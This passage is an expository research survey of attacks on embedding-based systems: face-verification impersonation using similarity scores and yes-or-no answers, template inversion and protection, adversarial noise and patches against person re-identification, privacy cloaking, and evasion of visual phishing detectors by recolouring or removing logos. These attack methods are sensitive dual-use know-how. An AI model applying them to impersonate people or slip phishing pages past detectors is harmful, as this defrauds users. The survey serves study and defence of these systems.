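| With the correction for mismatch | 70.89% | 48.98% | 2.83% |
| With better directions | 99.60% | 97.37% | 46.68% |
| With both | 99.67% | 98.20% | 56.10% |
| With both and the new face generator | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |

The better directions account for most of the gain at thresholds of 80 and 90, while at 99 the generator matters almost as much. At 99, the attack achieved little with fewer than about 50 queries. On two other collections, which include profile views and large age differences, it matched 95.24 and 96.87 percent of targets at the same threshold.

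On three open-source models at an FMR of one in a million, the attack's success rate on LFW ranged from 32.63 to 89.27 percent. The rate was lowest on a vision transformer that differed from the surrogate in architecture, loss and training data. The other two models had the same architecture as the surrogate, and their embeddings were more concentrated in the 100 chosen directions. The attack succeeded more often on them than on the surrogate itself, where the rate was 76.83 percent. The correction for mismatch, which helped on Rekognition, made little difference on these models and sometimes lowered the success rate.

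Even a success rate of 32.63 percent is about 326,000 times the one-in-a-million rate at which a random impostor would match. This comparison overstates the attack's advantage, because the attack uses 101 submissions for each victim, including the final picture. If 101 random strangers each tried once, the chance that at least one would match is about one in 10,000, so the attack would still be about 3,200 times as likely to succeed.

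The threshold for an FMR of one in a million may also have been stricter than that rate requires. Between an FMR of one in 100 and one in 100,000, each tenfold reduction raised the estimated thresholds by 0.05 to 0.08, but the last reduction, to one in a million, raised them by 0.16 to 0.23. Kim and colleagues estimated each threshold from repeated samples of 4,096 photographs, which give about 8.4 million pairs, so the threshold at one in a million depended on the eight or nine most similar pairs in a sample. If a few people appeared in the collection under two names, their pairs would raise the threshold, and the true success rates at one in a million would be higher than reported. At the threshold for one in 100,000, the attack matched 99.63 percent even on the vision transformer.

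Raising the threshold further would also turn away genuine users. On AgeDB, where photographs of one person can be years apart, the vision transformer at its strictest threshold accepted 50.33 percent of the rebuilt faces but only 32.03 percent of genuine pairs. The rebuilt faces did better because the attacker tries to match the enrolled photograph itself, while the real person has aged since it was taken.

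Two changes to the target model weakened the attack. A training loss that spreads embeddings more evenly reduced the success rate to 41.33 percent, compared with about 85 and 89 percent for the two ordinary models with the same architecture. Another model, designed to differ more from the geometry of open-source models, reduced it to 0.13 percent. That model was based on a proposal in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025). Both tests used the same surrogate, so they do not show how well the second defence would work against an attacker who trained a surrogate in the same way.

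### Conditions for the attack

The attack requires a service that returns numerical scores, allows about 100 queries against one person's enrolled face, and accepts an image without a live capture. Kim and colleagues submitted image files from public collections directly to Rekognition's programming interface and did not attack any company's login. A bank that uses Rekognition could add a liveness check and show customers only an acceptance or refusal. NIST's rules for government logins also require face login to be turned off after 100 failures, which would happen just before the attacker submitted the final picture.

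The attack is cheap. The attacker first needs the service's scores for all 4,950 pairs of query faces, but collects them only once and without a victim's template. Kim and colleagues put the service's fees at about 20 cents for the first victim and 10 cents for each one after that. They also point out that an insider who can read the service's raw responses can still see scores that are hidden from customers.

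The rebuilt faces passed Rekognition's face detector but barely resembled the victims. An employee comparing a rebuilt face with the victim's photo would probably notice the difference, so the attack mainly threatens automated decisions.

The paper does not mention a response from Amazon. The trade publication Biometric Update had already covered the 2024 attack in *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers*, which said that reconstructing faces from templates had been mostly theoretical until then, but that this might be changing.

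An attacker who can't get similarity scores from the target company may be able to buy them from the face recognition service the company uses. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) uses scores bought this way, for at most $100, to build a set of master faces suited to the service's model. Against several systems, including some built on Rekognition, the set succeeded more often than ordinary strangers' faces when the attacker had between 5 and 30 tries. Earlier master faces had transferred badly to models not used in the search. This attack avoids that problem by querying the target's own model through a different account.

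### Yes-or-no answers

Even a system that returns only an acceptance or refusal reveals information about the template. The accepted embeddings form a cap on the sphere, centred on the template. At the edge of the cap, the cosine similarity to the template equals the threshold, so each edge point an attacker finds gives the same kind of equation as a similarity score.

Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, recovered templates this way. They first needed one embedding that the system accepted. From there, they narrowed down the position of the edge in many directions by repeatedly halving the distance between an accepted point and a refused one. The average number of queries is

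$$\frac{1}{\text{FMR}}+Pd$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $P$ is the number of halvings for each edge point. With 512 dimensions and 20 halvings, the second term is 10,240. At FMRs of one in 100 and one in 1,000, the method recovered between 97.6 and 100 percent of templates with an error below 1 percent of the threshold. Adding a face generator, which rules out solutions that don't correspond to faces, cut the queries from more than 10,000 to about 2,000.

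At an FMR of one in a million, the first term alone would be a million queries, unless the attacker already had a picture that matched. A strict threshold therefore protects better against this attack than against one that uses scores. The attacker must also have the service's embedding model and submit embeddings directly, which someone holding a phone up to a bank's camera can't do. The threat is more realistic when the attacker controls the sensor or the software that sends embeddings to the matcher. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, the system accepted pictures rebuilt from yes-or-no answers more than 98 percent of the time.

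Rahimi and colleagues also tested numerical scores, and found that about 50 well-chosen queries recovered the whole template almost exactly. Fifty scores can't normally determine the 512 values in a template, so the embeddings in those tests must have lain almost entirely in about 50 directions. In Kim and colleagues' surrogate, even the best 100 directions gave an average cosine of only 0.64. The number of scores needed to recover a template therefore depends heavily on the model.

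### From a stolen template to a face

An attacker with a leaked template database doesn't need similarity scores. In a template inversion attack, the attacker turns a template back into a picture that the system accepts.

The attacker computes the embeddings of many photographs and trains a network to reverse the face model by rebuilding each photograph from its embedding. One part of the loss compares the pixels of the rebuilt and original photographs. Another compares their embeddings, so the network learns to preserve what the matcher compares even where the picture looks wrong. The attacker needs the stolen templates only after training.

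The published success rates are high, but most were measured at lenient thresholds. Kim and colleagues list seven inversion attacks that matched between 94.35 and 98 percent of LFW targets at an FMR of one in 1,000. One of them, described by Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuca and Marcel in *Vulnerability of State-of-the-Art Face Recognition Models to Template Inversion Attack* (2024), reached 96.48 percent. An eighth attack matched 73.04 percent at an FMR of one in 10,000.

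*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts a rebuilt face as a success at a cosine similarity of only about 0.11. That is below the threshold for a false match rate of one in 100 on the four models that Kim and colleagues measured. However, the paper checks each face on a different model from the one that produced the embedding, which makes the attacker's task harder.

Newer inversion networks may also work at strict thresholds. Kim and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 for theirs on LFW, up from 0.88 for an older network. This figure appears to be the average cosine between the original embedding and that of the rebuilt face. If so, a face rebuilt from a complete template would typically pass even at a threshold of 0.55. Their attack on similarity scores does worse because it starts from an incomplete estimate of the template.

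A thief who lacks the service's model can use the shared geometry. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) starts with a generator trained on 42 million images to produce faces from one model's embeddings. A small network, the adapter, translates stolen embeddings from another model into the form the generator takes as input. A partial leak can also be useful to a thief. In *Face Reconstruction from Partially Leaked Facial Embeddings*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) trained a network to rebuild faces from only part of each template.

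The harm extends beyond one login. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues warn that a rebuilt face may reveal a person's race, gender and age. McNeely-White and colleagues note that someone with a labelled gallery could identify the person behind an anonymous template by translating it into the gallery's space. Yet according to *DiffMI* (2025), operators often store embeddings unencrypted because they don't regard them as sensitive.

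### Template protection

A customer can change a stolen password but not their face. Template protection therefore tries to give stored templates three properties, set out in the standard ISO/IEC 24745. Irreversibility means nobody can feasibly recover the original embedding from what the service stores. Unlinkability means nobody can tell that two services' records belong to the same person. Renewability means the service can cancel a stolen record and issue a new one from the same face.

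To protect templates, a service can transform each embedding with a secret key, such as a random rotation that differs for every customer. The service stores the rotated template and applies the same rotation to each new selfie. Rotations preserve angles, so the scores and error rates stay the same. Two services with different keys store unrelated vectors, and a service can choose a new rotation after a leak. But a thief who also steals the key can undo the rotation. If all customers shared one rotation, a thief with photographs of a few hundred of them could estimate it much as McNeely-White and colleagues aligned two models.

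Practical schemes use transformations that are harder to undo, though researchers are still studying how hard. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (2026) concerns ways to make one such scheme, PolyProtect, harder to invert. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (2026) considers system-specific keys.

*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) proposes retraining the model as another way to renew templates. It argues that separately trained copies of a network produce incompatible embeddings, so switching to a new copy would make stolen templates useless. Rubab and colleagues agree that the embeddings don't match directly, but their linear maps made embeddings from different models compatible. Retraining therefore offers little protection against a thief who can obtain embeddings of the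 same faces from both models.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute a similarity score from encrypted embeddings without decrypting them. Someone who steals the database but not the key gets nothing usable, and matching can stay just as accurate. But the matcher still has to produce correct answers, and Rahimi and colleagues' attack uses only those answers, so it works against any template protection that preserves the matching decisions.

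*Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) tested template protection, encryption and random noise, and concluded that none was enough on its own. It proposes compressing the embedding, encrypting it and applying an irreversible transformation while it is encrypted. A thief who obtained the decryption key would recover only the transformed version. This limits the damage from a stolen database, but an attacker who can query the matcher often enough can still learn from its results.

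## Person re-identification under attack

Person re-identification has no enrolment, unlike face verification, so its gallery can include anyone who walked past a camera. An operator might start with one picture of a man leaving a shop after a theft and want to know where else the cameras recorded him.

### From footage to a ranked list

A detector draws a box around each person in the footage, and the software computes an embedding from each crop. A search then ranks the crops by their similarity to the operator's probe.

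Errors in detecting people affect every later step. A box that cuts off someone's legs or includes a second pedestrian can produce a misleading embedding. If the detector misses someone, no crop of them enters the gallery, so no search can find them.

Researchers measure accuracy on public collections of labelled crops. According to *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Person Re-Identification* (2026), Market-1501 contains 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras, and MSMT17 contains 126,441 images of 4,101 people from 15 cameras. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) explains that the tests search across cameras, so a match from the probe's own camera usually doesn't count. Two crops from one camera, taken seconds apart, share a background, pose and lighting, which would make them too easy to match.

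### Measuring a ranking

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes for which the first result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also accounts for where the other correct results appear in the ranking.

Suppose the gallery has five crops, and two of them show the man from the shop. A search puts his crops in first and fourth place. The first result is correct, so this probe counts towards rank-1 accuracy. The precision at each correct result is the share of results up to that place that are correct. It is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so the average precision is 0.75. If he takes off his jacket and his crops fall to second and fifth place, the first result is wrong and the average precision drops to (1/2 + 2/5)/2 = 0.45. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all probes.

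Even if his two crops ranked last, the average precision would be 0.33. An mAP near zero is only possible in a large gallery, where correct results can rank much lower. For example, a single correct crop in 250th place gives an average precision of 0.004.

### Benchmark accuracy and new cameras

When Market-1501 appeared in 2015, the best rank-1 accuracy on it was 44.4 percent, according to Bai and colleagues. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 96.5 percent, with an mAP of 92.5 percent. On MSMT17, which has more cameras and more varied lighting, the same model's rank-1 accuracy is 86.8 percent.

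Standard tests like these use new people but the same cameras as the training images. A shopping centre that installs the software has no labelled pictures from its own cameras, and accuracy falls when the background, lighting or camera angle differs from the training data. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (2025) surveys this problem. *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement* tries to reduce the drop in accuracy by training a model on labelled images from one camera network and then adapting it to unlabelled images from another.

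Changed clothes cause a similar problem. In Hadsell and colleagues' experiment with shifted digits, the network learned to ignore shifts only when the training pairs labeled shifted copies as similar. If each person in the training data wears one outfit, the outfit is a reliable clue, and training doesn't teach the network to ignore it. Researchers therefore test changed clothes on separate datasets, a setting that *Thinking Before Matching* calls highly challenging. Even without a change of clothes, a comparison model in that paper ranked a stranger on a bicycle first under severe lighting changes, because the stranger had a similar dark silhouette.

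The simplest way to evade re-identification needs no computation. *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that a bag, a hat or a pair of glasses can be enough to cause a wrong match.

### Who uses it

US police already search video for people by clothing and build. The Marshall Project (2025) describes Veritone's Track, a tool that searches by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, but not skin colour. Federal attorneys at the Department of Justice have used it in criminal investigations, according to Biometric Update. BGR repeats a figure of 400 customers for Veritone's AI technology, but some of them may use only the company's other AI tools.

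Part of the appeal is legal. At least a dozen US states limit the use of face recognition, according to Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025). StateScoop quotes Veritone's claim that Track works "without using biometric data", and The Marshall Project says that most of these laws therefore don't cover it. But a search by body and clothing can follow one person through a city while they wear the same clothes.

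Police Scotland (2024) consulted the public on similar software and announced a pilot in a September 2026 update. From 14 September to 14 December 2026, officers can use BriefCam to search footage from about 100 cameras in Aberdeen for descriptions such as "red jacket". BriefCam's face recognition is switched off for the pilot, and the results will inform a decision on a national rollout. Searching for a description differs from ranking crops against a probe image, and the announcement doesn't explain how BriefCam finds matches. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* mentions a video search system on trial with two other, unnamed forces.

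The evidence for transport hubs and shops is weaker. In a press release, Lumeo says its software computes an embedding for every person its cameras detect and returns a ranked timeline of matching clips. It suggests using this to find missing people in transit hubs and to follow shoplifters from one store to another. But Lumeo names no customer, and the only endorsement in the release comes from an anonymous security director. The release shows that re-identification is on sale for these places, but not that anyone uses it there.

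None of these accounts includes an independent accuracy test. The system the two UK forces are trialling reportedly speeds up video searches by 60 percent, but that figure doesn't measure how often its matches are wrong.

### How a large gallery multiplies errors

If comparisons are independent, the chance that a search of $N$ references returns at least one false match is

$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^N\approx 1-e^{-N\times\text{FMR}}$$

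At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the chance of at least one false match is 1 percent for a gallery of 10,000 references and 63 percent for a gallery of a million. That FMR comes from tests of face recognition, and crops of distant people in dark coats are much harder to tell apart. At an FMR of one in 10,000, a search of a million crops would return 100 false matches on average.

Real comparisons aren't independent, because someone who resembles the suspect may pass 30 cameras and leave 30 similar crops. Either most of these match or none do. False matches then affect fewer searches than the formula predicts, but they occur in groups, and a group from one person could look like the suspect's route through the city.

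A larger gallery also harms a ranked search that uses no threshold. Suppose one stranger's crop in 1,000 scores higher than the suspect's true match. About 20 strangers' crops would rank above the match in Market-1501's test gallery of about 20,000 images, and 1,000 would in a gallery of a million. If each of the Aberdeen cameras recorded just one pedestrian a minute, a day's footage would contain 144,000 crops, about seven times as many images as Market-1501's gallery. An operator who knows when and where a crime happened can limit the search to an hour of footage, which would contain 6,000 crops.

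A false match on clothing doesn't give police a name, so they would have to identify the person another way, perhaps through a vehicle or a face search. The person they identify may then have to account for someone else's movements. According to Marketplace, innocent people have been arrested and detained because of false matches in face recognition. Clothing is weaker evidence than a face because many people own the same jacket, and an officer who checks the match by comparing jackets repeats the comparison that produced the error. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reports a wider concern that AI tools make evidence harder to challenge in court.

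### Adding noise to stored images

Early attacks on re-identification added faint noise to image files. Bai and colleagues computed the noise from the gradient of the distance between embeddings and changed each pixel value in the gallery images by at most 5 out of 255. On Market-1501, this reduced their main model's mean average precision (mAP) from 77.5 to 0.4 percent. Noise of the same strength aimed at the model's classification output reduced mAP only to 52.9 percent, which supports their argument for attacking the distance directly.

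The noise was less effective against models it was not prepared on. Noise prepared on a single other model never brought the main model's mAP below 22.3 percent. Preparing it on three other models at once lowered the mAP to about 15 percent.

To use this attack, someone would need to edit the stored footage. An insider with that access could also delete the footage, although a gap would be easier to notice than faint noise. The attack is therefore better evidence of how fragile the embeddings are than of what a passer-by could do.

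Wang and colleagues trained a second network to produce the noise, so they didn't have to optimise it for each image. They trained this network with a reversed triplet loss, which pushed apart the embeddings of one person's crops and pulled together those of different people. With changes of up to 16 brightness steps, the noise cut the rank-1 accuracy of AlignedReID, one of the best models of the time, from 91.8 to 1.4 percent on Market-1501. With a limit of ten steps, accuracy fell only to 24.4 percent.

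Noise prepared on AlignedReID also reduced the rank-1 accuracy of three other models on Market-1501, from around 90 percent to between 14.8 and 31.7 percent. In a harder test, both the target model and its image collection, DukeMTMC-reID, were new to the attacker. One model's accuracy in this test fell from 72.0 to 19.4 percent.

Both papers tested HACNN, a model that uses attention to give more weight to informative parts of the image. Bai and colleagues found that it resisted transferred noise better than their other models and suggested that attention might help. Wang and colleagues found that its accuracy fell further under transferred noise than that of the other two models they tested, and suggested that attention might be harmful. A model's resistance to one attack is therefore poor evidence of its resistance to another.

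Wang and colleagues found no public re-identification service to test, so they instead tested a Baidu service that describes the people in a picture. They report that they fooled it.

### Patches

A pedestrian could wear a patch with an adversarial pattern instead of editing footage. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) credits AdvPattern, a 2019 attack that used printable patterns, as the first physical attack on re-identification. With support from Bedfordshire Police, Claudel, Guo and Xing trained a network to generate a patch from a picture of the person. During training, they pasted the patch at random positions and warped or blurred it so that it would depend less on exact placement.

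The patches were generated using OSNet, a compact re-identification model, and were also tested on a ResNet-50 model that the patch generator had not used. The table gives the mAP for each kind of patch.

| Patch on the probe | OSNet (white-box) | ResNet-50 (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random pattern | 75% | 68% |
| Adversarial pattern | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Natural-looking adversarial pattern | 5% | 43% |

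The random pattern did much less damage, so covering part of the person explains only a little of the effect. But the black-box test was mild, because Claudel and colleagues trained both models on Market-1501 with the same kinds of loss. Such models would likely have similar weaknesses, given the previous section's argument about shared geometry.

The test collection for these figures is unnamed but is probably Market-1501, because a result of 0.3 percent for DukeMTMC-reID is reported separately. The test may have been easier than the standard one. Without a patch, OSNet's first result was correct for 100 percent of probes, while the much newer model in *Thinking Before Matching* reaches 96.5 percent on Market-1501. Counting matches from the probe's own camera could produce a figure as high as 100 percent.

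Claudel and colleagues only pasted these patches into image files, leaving physical tests to future work. Making the patches less noticeable also weakened them. With the natural-looking version, the ResNet-50 model still ranked the right person first for 87 percent of probes. Making the patch three times smaller raised the mAP after the attack to as much as 60 percent.

Claudel and colleagues put the patch on the probe and compared it with ordinary gallery images, as if the wearer had put it on or taken it off between cameras. If someone wore the patch all day, both crops would contain the same striking pattern. In face images, they found that the patch drew nearly all of the model's attention. If the same happens with whole bodies, two crops of the wearer could match because of the patch. They did not test this harder case.

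Impersonation was harder too. On the ResNet-50 model, a patch raised the average similarity to the chosen target from 66 to 77 percent and lowered the similarity to the wearer's own identity from 85 to 76 percent. The wearer was then about equally similar to both identities, so a search for either person could find them.

### Suspects and protesters

Bai and colleagues mention two possible users of the same method, a criminal who wants to hide in a database and a person with a sensitive identity who needs protection from tracking.

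Police may not notice when an evasion attack succeeds. A search that misses the suspect still returns a ranked list, and an investigator who finds only other people in it may wrongly conclude that the suspect was never there, which harms the victim of the crime.

Evasion may be the only way for people who aren't suspected of anything to opt out of re-identification. They never agreed to be in the gallery, and the rules on face recognition may not cover a search by clothing. The Spokesman-Review reports that AI can analyse hours of protest footage in minutes, making it easier for police to track a participant long after the demonstration. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy organisation, says in the article that such tools could "supercharge" surveillance.

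A model that resists these attacks would find the thief and the protester equally well. Whether that is an improvement depends on who runs the search, what they may look for and how long they keep the footage. A thief who wants to leave a shop unnoticed would do better to change jackets than to wear a conspicuous patch, which suits protesters better because they may not mind attracting attention in a crowd.

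### Face paint and cloaked photographs

Most privacy tools of this kind target face recognition. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed stripes and chevrons that anyone could paint on their face. They adjusted the width, angle and colours of the pattern to lower the similarity between embeddings. The same pattern is meant to work on every face, so users don't have to run the calculation themselves.

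In simulation, the results varied widely between models. One chevron pattern, prepared on a version of FaceNet and limited to a fixed set of colours, reduced that model's recognition rate to 3.7 percent. But TransFace, a newer vision transformer, still recognised 70.8 percent of faces, and IResNet50, a convolutional model, recognised 83.1 percent. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that their patterns work well against convolutional models and less consistently against transformers, but the IResNet50 result shows that some convolutional models also resist them.

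They then took 1,120 photographs of 20 people wearing three patterns. The simulation had overestimated the effect of the paint, although it generally ranked the patterns and models in the right order. Face paint also leaves the body and clothes unchanged, so it would do little against a tool like Track. If a system accepts descriptions, an operator could even search for the stripes.

Cloaking tools instead alter a person's photograph before they post it online, so that a face search can't link it to other pictures of them. *Phantom* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool on four face models, each time using the other three as surrogates. On average, the search failed to rank the matching picture first for 95.0 percent of cloaked photographs. For unaltered photographs, the failure rate was 4.0 to 18.0 percent, depending on the model. With TIP-IM, an older cloaking tool, it was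 65.2 to 84.5 percent on the same models.

These were the same four models that Ahmadieh and Karimian attacked with generated images, and they include FaceNet, from 2015. Success against them doesn't show that a cloak will work against newer models. There is reason to doubt it, because in the *RobustBlack* tests on image classifiers, an attack prepared on an ordinary surrogate almost never worked on a model trained to resist attacks.

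A cloak also has to last longer than an attack on a login, which only has to succeed once. The owner of a photo can't change the cloak on copies that others have saved, but the company running the face search can recompute its whole gallery whenever it gets a better model. The company can also use other photos of the same person, so one uncloaked photo posted by a friend may be enough to find them.

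## Phishing detection by visual similarity

Visual phishing detection looks for pages that resemble a brand but have an address the brand doesn't own. It relies on the phisher having to keep the brand recognisable, since otherwise the victim won't type in a password. Within that constraint, the phisher can change how the page looks whenever a detector starts to recognise it, unlike someone who has already posted a cloaked photograph.

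Browsers have mostly instead blocked addresses that somebody has already reported. *VisualPhishNet* (Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz, 2019) cites evidence that these blocklists are slow to catch new pages that hide their content from automated visitors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes Google Safe Browsing as one such blocklist. The image-based detectors discussed here are research systems with public code, so their error rates don't measure how many phishing pages get past a particular browser or mail filter.

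### Comparing whole pages

VisualPhishNet detects phishing pages by comparing screenshots. It first checks the page's address and passes any page on a trusted website's own domain. For any other page, a network turns the screenshot into an embedding, and the detector measures its distance to the embeddings of pages from the trusted websites. If any of these is too close, the detector flags the page as an imitation. Otherwise it treats the page as an unrelated website.

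Earlier systems tried to match a phishing page to the specific genuine page it copied. A phisher could evade them by copying a page that wasn't on file, or by changing the background picture. Abdelnabi and colleagues wanted a network to recognise a website's general look instead, so they followed the links on the home pages of 155 websites and saved 9,363 screenshots. They trained the network with triplets in which the anchor and the positive are two pages from one website and the negative comes from another. A bank's home page, loan calculator and login form should then have similar embeddings, even if they share little beyond the logo, colours and style. The training data also included some phishing pages, to teach the network to associate clumsy copies with their targets.

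Using a general-purpose image network, Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the phishing pages they studied were about as far from the genuine pages of the websites they imitated as pages from unrelated websites were. A detector that looks only for near-copies would miss many of these phishing pages.

The reference list can be fairly short because phishers concentrate on famous brands. About 88 percent of the phishing pages that Abdelnabi and colleagues collected targeted websites on two ranking services' lists of popular sites. Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023) write in *Attacking logo-based phishing detectors with adversarial perturbations* that phishers target about 200 brands.

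### Comparing logos

Phishpedia, a detector published in 2021, compares logos instead of whole pages. One network finds the logo in a screenshot of the page, and a second computes an embedding from the cropped logo. The detector compares this embedding with those of the logos on its reference list. If the best similarity score is at least 0.83, Phishpedia identifies the brand and flags the page if its domain isn't one that the brand uses.

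A company's logo varies much less than its web pages, but one picture per brand is still not enough. The reference list Ji and colleagues used for logo-based detectors had 3,064 logos for 277 brands, about 11 per brand.

As in any gallery search, a longer list of brands gives more chances for a false match. If a local bakery's logo happens to resemble a brand's, the domain check would not correct the mistake, because the bakery's website is not on that brand's domain. A phishing detector therefore needs a strict threshold for a match, which makes evasion easier.

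For example, a phisher copies a bank's blue logo exactly, and the copy scores 0.97. Phishpedia identifies the bank, finds that the page's address isn't the bank's, and flags the page. The phisher then changes the logo to green, and the score falls to 0.80. The logo's embedding is now 37° from the reference, beyond the 34° limit, so Phishpedia identifies no brand, doesn't check the address, and lets the page pass.

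Lowering the threshold to 0.78 would catch this page, but it would also flag more legitimate websites with similar logos. Ji and colleagues altered the YouTube logo in various ways and measured how Phishpedia scored each version. Most still scored around 0.9. The score dropped to between 0.5 and 0.6 when they changed the logo's colour, placed another brand's logo beside it, or removed it, so slightly lowering the threshold would not have caught those versions.

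The same thing can happen with whole screenshots. For one phishing page without a logo, VisualPhishNet's closest reference belonged to the right brand, but the distance was 1.11, above the limit of 1, so the page passed as genuine.

### Login forms and web searches

A brand's logo on another company's domain isn't always a sign of phishing. A news article may show a bank's logo, and an online shop may show the logos of the payment services it accepts. PhishIntention, which builds on Phishpedia, therefore also checks whether the page asks for a password or other credentials. It looks for a login form in the screenshot and in the page's HTML. If it finds none, it looks for links that might lead to one.

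PhishIntention also uses the text in the logo. For one imitation of Facebook with altered lettering, its score for the logo was 0.95, while Phishpedia's was below the threshold.

DynaPhish addresses the limits of a fixed reference list by using Google searches to identify the brand a page appears to represent and adding new brands to the list as it finds them. The searches take time and cost money, so Ji and colleagues tested DynaPhish on only 4,190 pages.

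These additions also give phishers more steps to attack. A page with no login form when PhishIntention examines it can pass even if the logo matches perfectly. Ji and colleagues list removing the login form as one way real phishing pages avoid detection.

### Results on real phishing pages

Ji and colleagues tested the detectors on phishing pages reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, between July 2021 and July 2023. They sorted the screenshots into 4,190 groups of similar pages and took at most 1,000 pages from each group, so that the most common designs would not dominate the results. This left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. Of these, 312,355 imitated the 110 brands on the detectors' reference lists.

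For six of the seven detectors, the table shows the share of phishing pages each one flagged. The last column gives the share of flagged pages for which the detector also named the right brand. That column covers only listed brands, with newer references added.

| Detector | Listed brands, original references | Listed brands, newer references added | All brands, newer references added | Right brand named |
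|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 74.5% | 88.0% | 70.5% | 96.7% |
| PhishIntention | 65.6% | 66.2% | 52.7% | 97.7% |
| Involution | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 99.6% |
| VisualPhishNet | 39.1% | 40.6% | 41.3% | 66.0% |
| PhishZoo | 77.2% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 33.3% |
| EMD | 30.6% | 31.3% | 30.3% | 22.9% |

Involution is a general image-recognition network that Ji and colleagues applied to logos. PhishZoo and EMD are older methods that don't use learned embeddings. PhishZoo matches distinctive points in images and uses keywords from the page. EMD compares two screenshots by their colours and where those colours appear.

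PhishZoo seems to be the best detector in the "all brands" column, but it also flagged 93.2 percent of genuine pages, and a detector that flags nearly every page will catch most phishing pages too. Some of these false positives came from its choice of keywords, which sometimes included words such as "the" and "in" as signs of a particular brand.

Phishpedia caught 42,207 more phishing pages after Ji and colleagues added 103 logos to its original reference list of 3,064. When a company changes its logo, phishers can copy the new version immediately, and Phishpedia may miss it until somebody updates the list. VisualPhishNet gained little from new screenshots, probably because web pages vary too much for a hundred extra examples to cover the differences.

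Phishpedia flagged about 31 percent of the pages that imitate unlisted brands, a figure calculated by subtracting the listed brands from the totals. These pages should go unflagged because the detector has no reference for the brands they imitate, so it must have matched the flagged ones to listed brands. Some may have been false matches, but others probably also carried a listed brand's logo, since many login forms offer sign-in through another company.

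A later test supports the second explanation. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, ran Phishpedia on the genuine websites of 243 brands, most of which were not on its original list. Phishpedia flagged only six, and PhishIntention flagged one. If false matches accounted for most of the 31 percent, Phishpedia would probably have flagged many more.

PhishIntention's detection rate is low partly because it is designed to ignore pages that don't ask for credentials. The test may also have lowered the rate, because many of the phishing pages were no longer online and the detector could not follow links to look for a login form.

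None of these figures measures the share of all phishing pages that a detector would catch. The test included only pages that someone had already reported. The crawler reached only 39 percent of the reported addresses, and the researchers removed error pages and pages that showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Phishers use CAPTCHAs to hide from detectors, so the test left out some of the pages that are hardest to examine.

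### What the missed pages look like

Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 detection failures by hand and sorted the causes into 34 types. Of these, 22 concern the logo, which phishers had recoloured, stretched, blurred, cropped, combined with another logo or left out. One page replaced the lower-case "facebook" with "FACEBOOK" in a different font. Other failures involved pop-ups that covered part of the page, or login forms with altered text, buttons or colours.

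In VisualPhishNet's threat model, Abdelnabi and colleagues assumed that phishers would avoid obvious changes, such as a very different logo or colour scheme, because victims might notice. The reported pages show that real phishers do make such changes, though we can't tell from them how many victims were fooled.

Ji and colleagues describe the changes as strategies, but some may have been accidental. Researchers can learn from missed pages which changes get past detectors, but not why the phishers made them. A phisher who types the company's name in capitals may not have a copy of the logo, and an outdated logo could come from an old phishing kit, a ready-made set of files for building fake pages. Abdelnabi and colleagues also found phishing pages that barely resembled the websites they imitated.

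### Altered logos on look-alike domains

Ji and colleagues altered the logos on genuine pages from 110 brands to measure the effect of each change separately. They paired each altered page with about a dozen look-alike addresses, such as "faceb00k.com". The table shows the share of these pairs that Phishpedia and PhishIntention flagged.

| Change to the page | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
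| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Logo enlarged by 10 percent | 68.7% | 23.2% |
| Logo rotated slightly | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Projected gradient perturbation | 57.2% | 19.6% |
| Logo replaced with another brand's | 45.9% | 18.2% |
| Capitalisation changed | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Font changed | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Whole page blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Colour changed | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

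Removing the logo or changing its colour weakened Phishpedia's detection far more than the computed perturbation did. A phisher can make either change with ordinary design software and no knowledge of the detector.

Even without any changes, Phishpedia flagged only 67.7 percent of the combinations. Some of this loss comes from the domain check rather than the embeddings. The check compares the main part of the address and ignores the ending, so "capitalone.aaa" can pass for Capital One's real domain, "capitalone.com". The software that splits addresses into parts also makes mistakes, such as reading "home.barclays", a genuine address of the bank Barclays, as belonging to something called "home".

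Replacing the logo with one from another brand had a smaller effect than removing it. Phishpedia named the imitated brand on fewer than 4 percent of the pages it flagged in this test. Usually it had matched the replacement logo, found that the address didn't belong to that brand either, and flagged the page. A replacement logo from a company that isn't on the reference list would therefore be more likely to evade detection.

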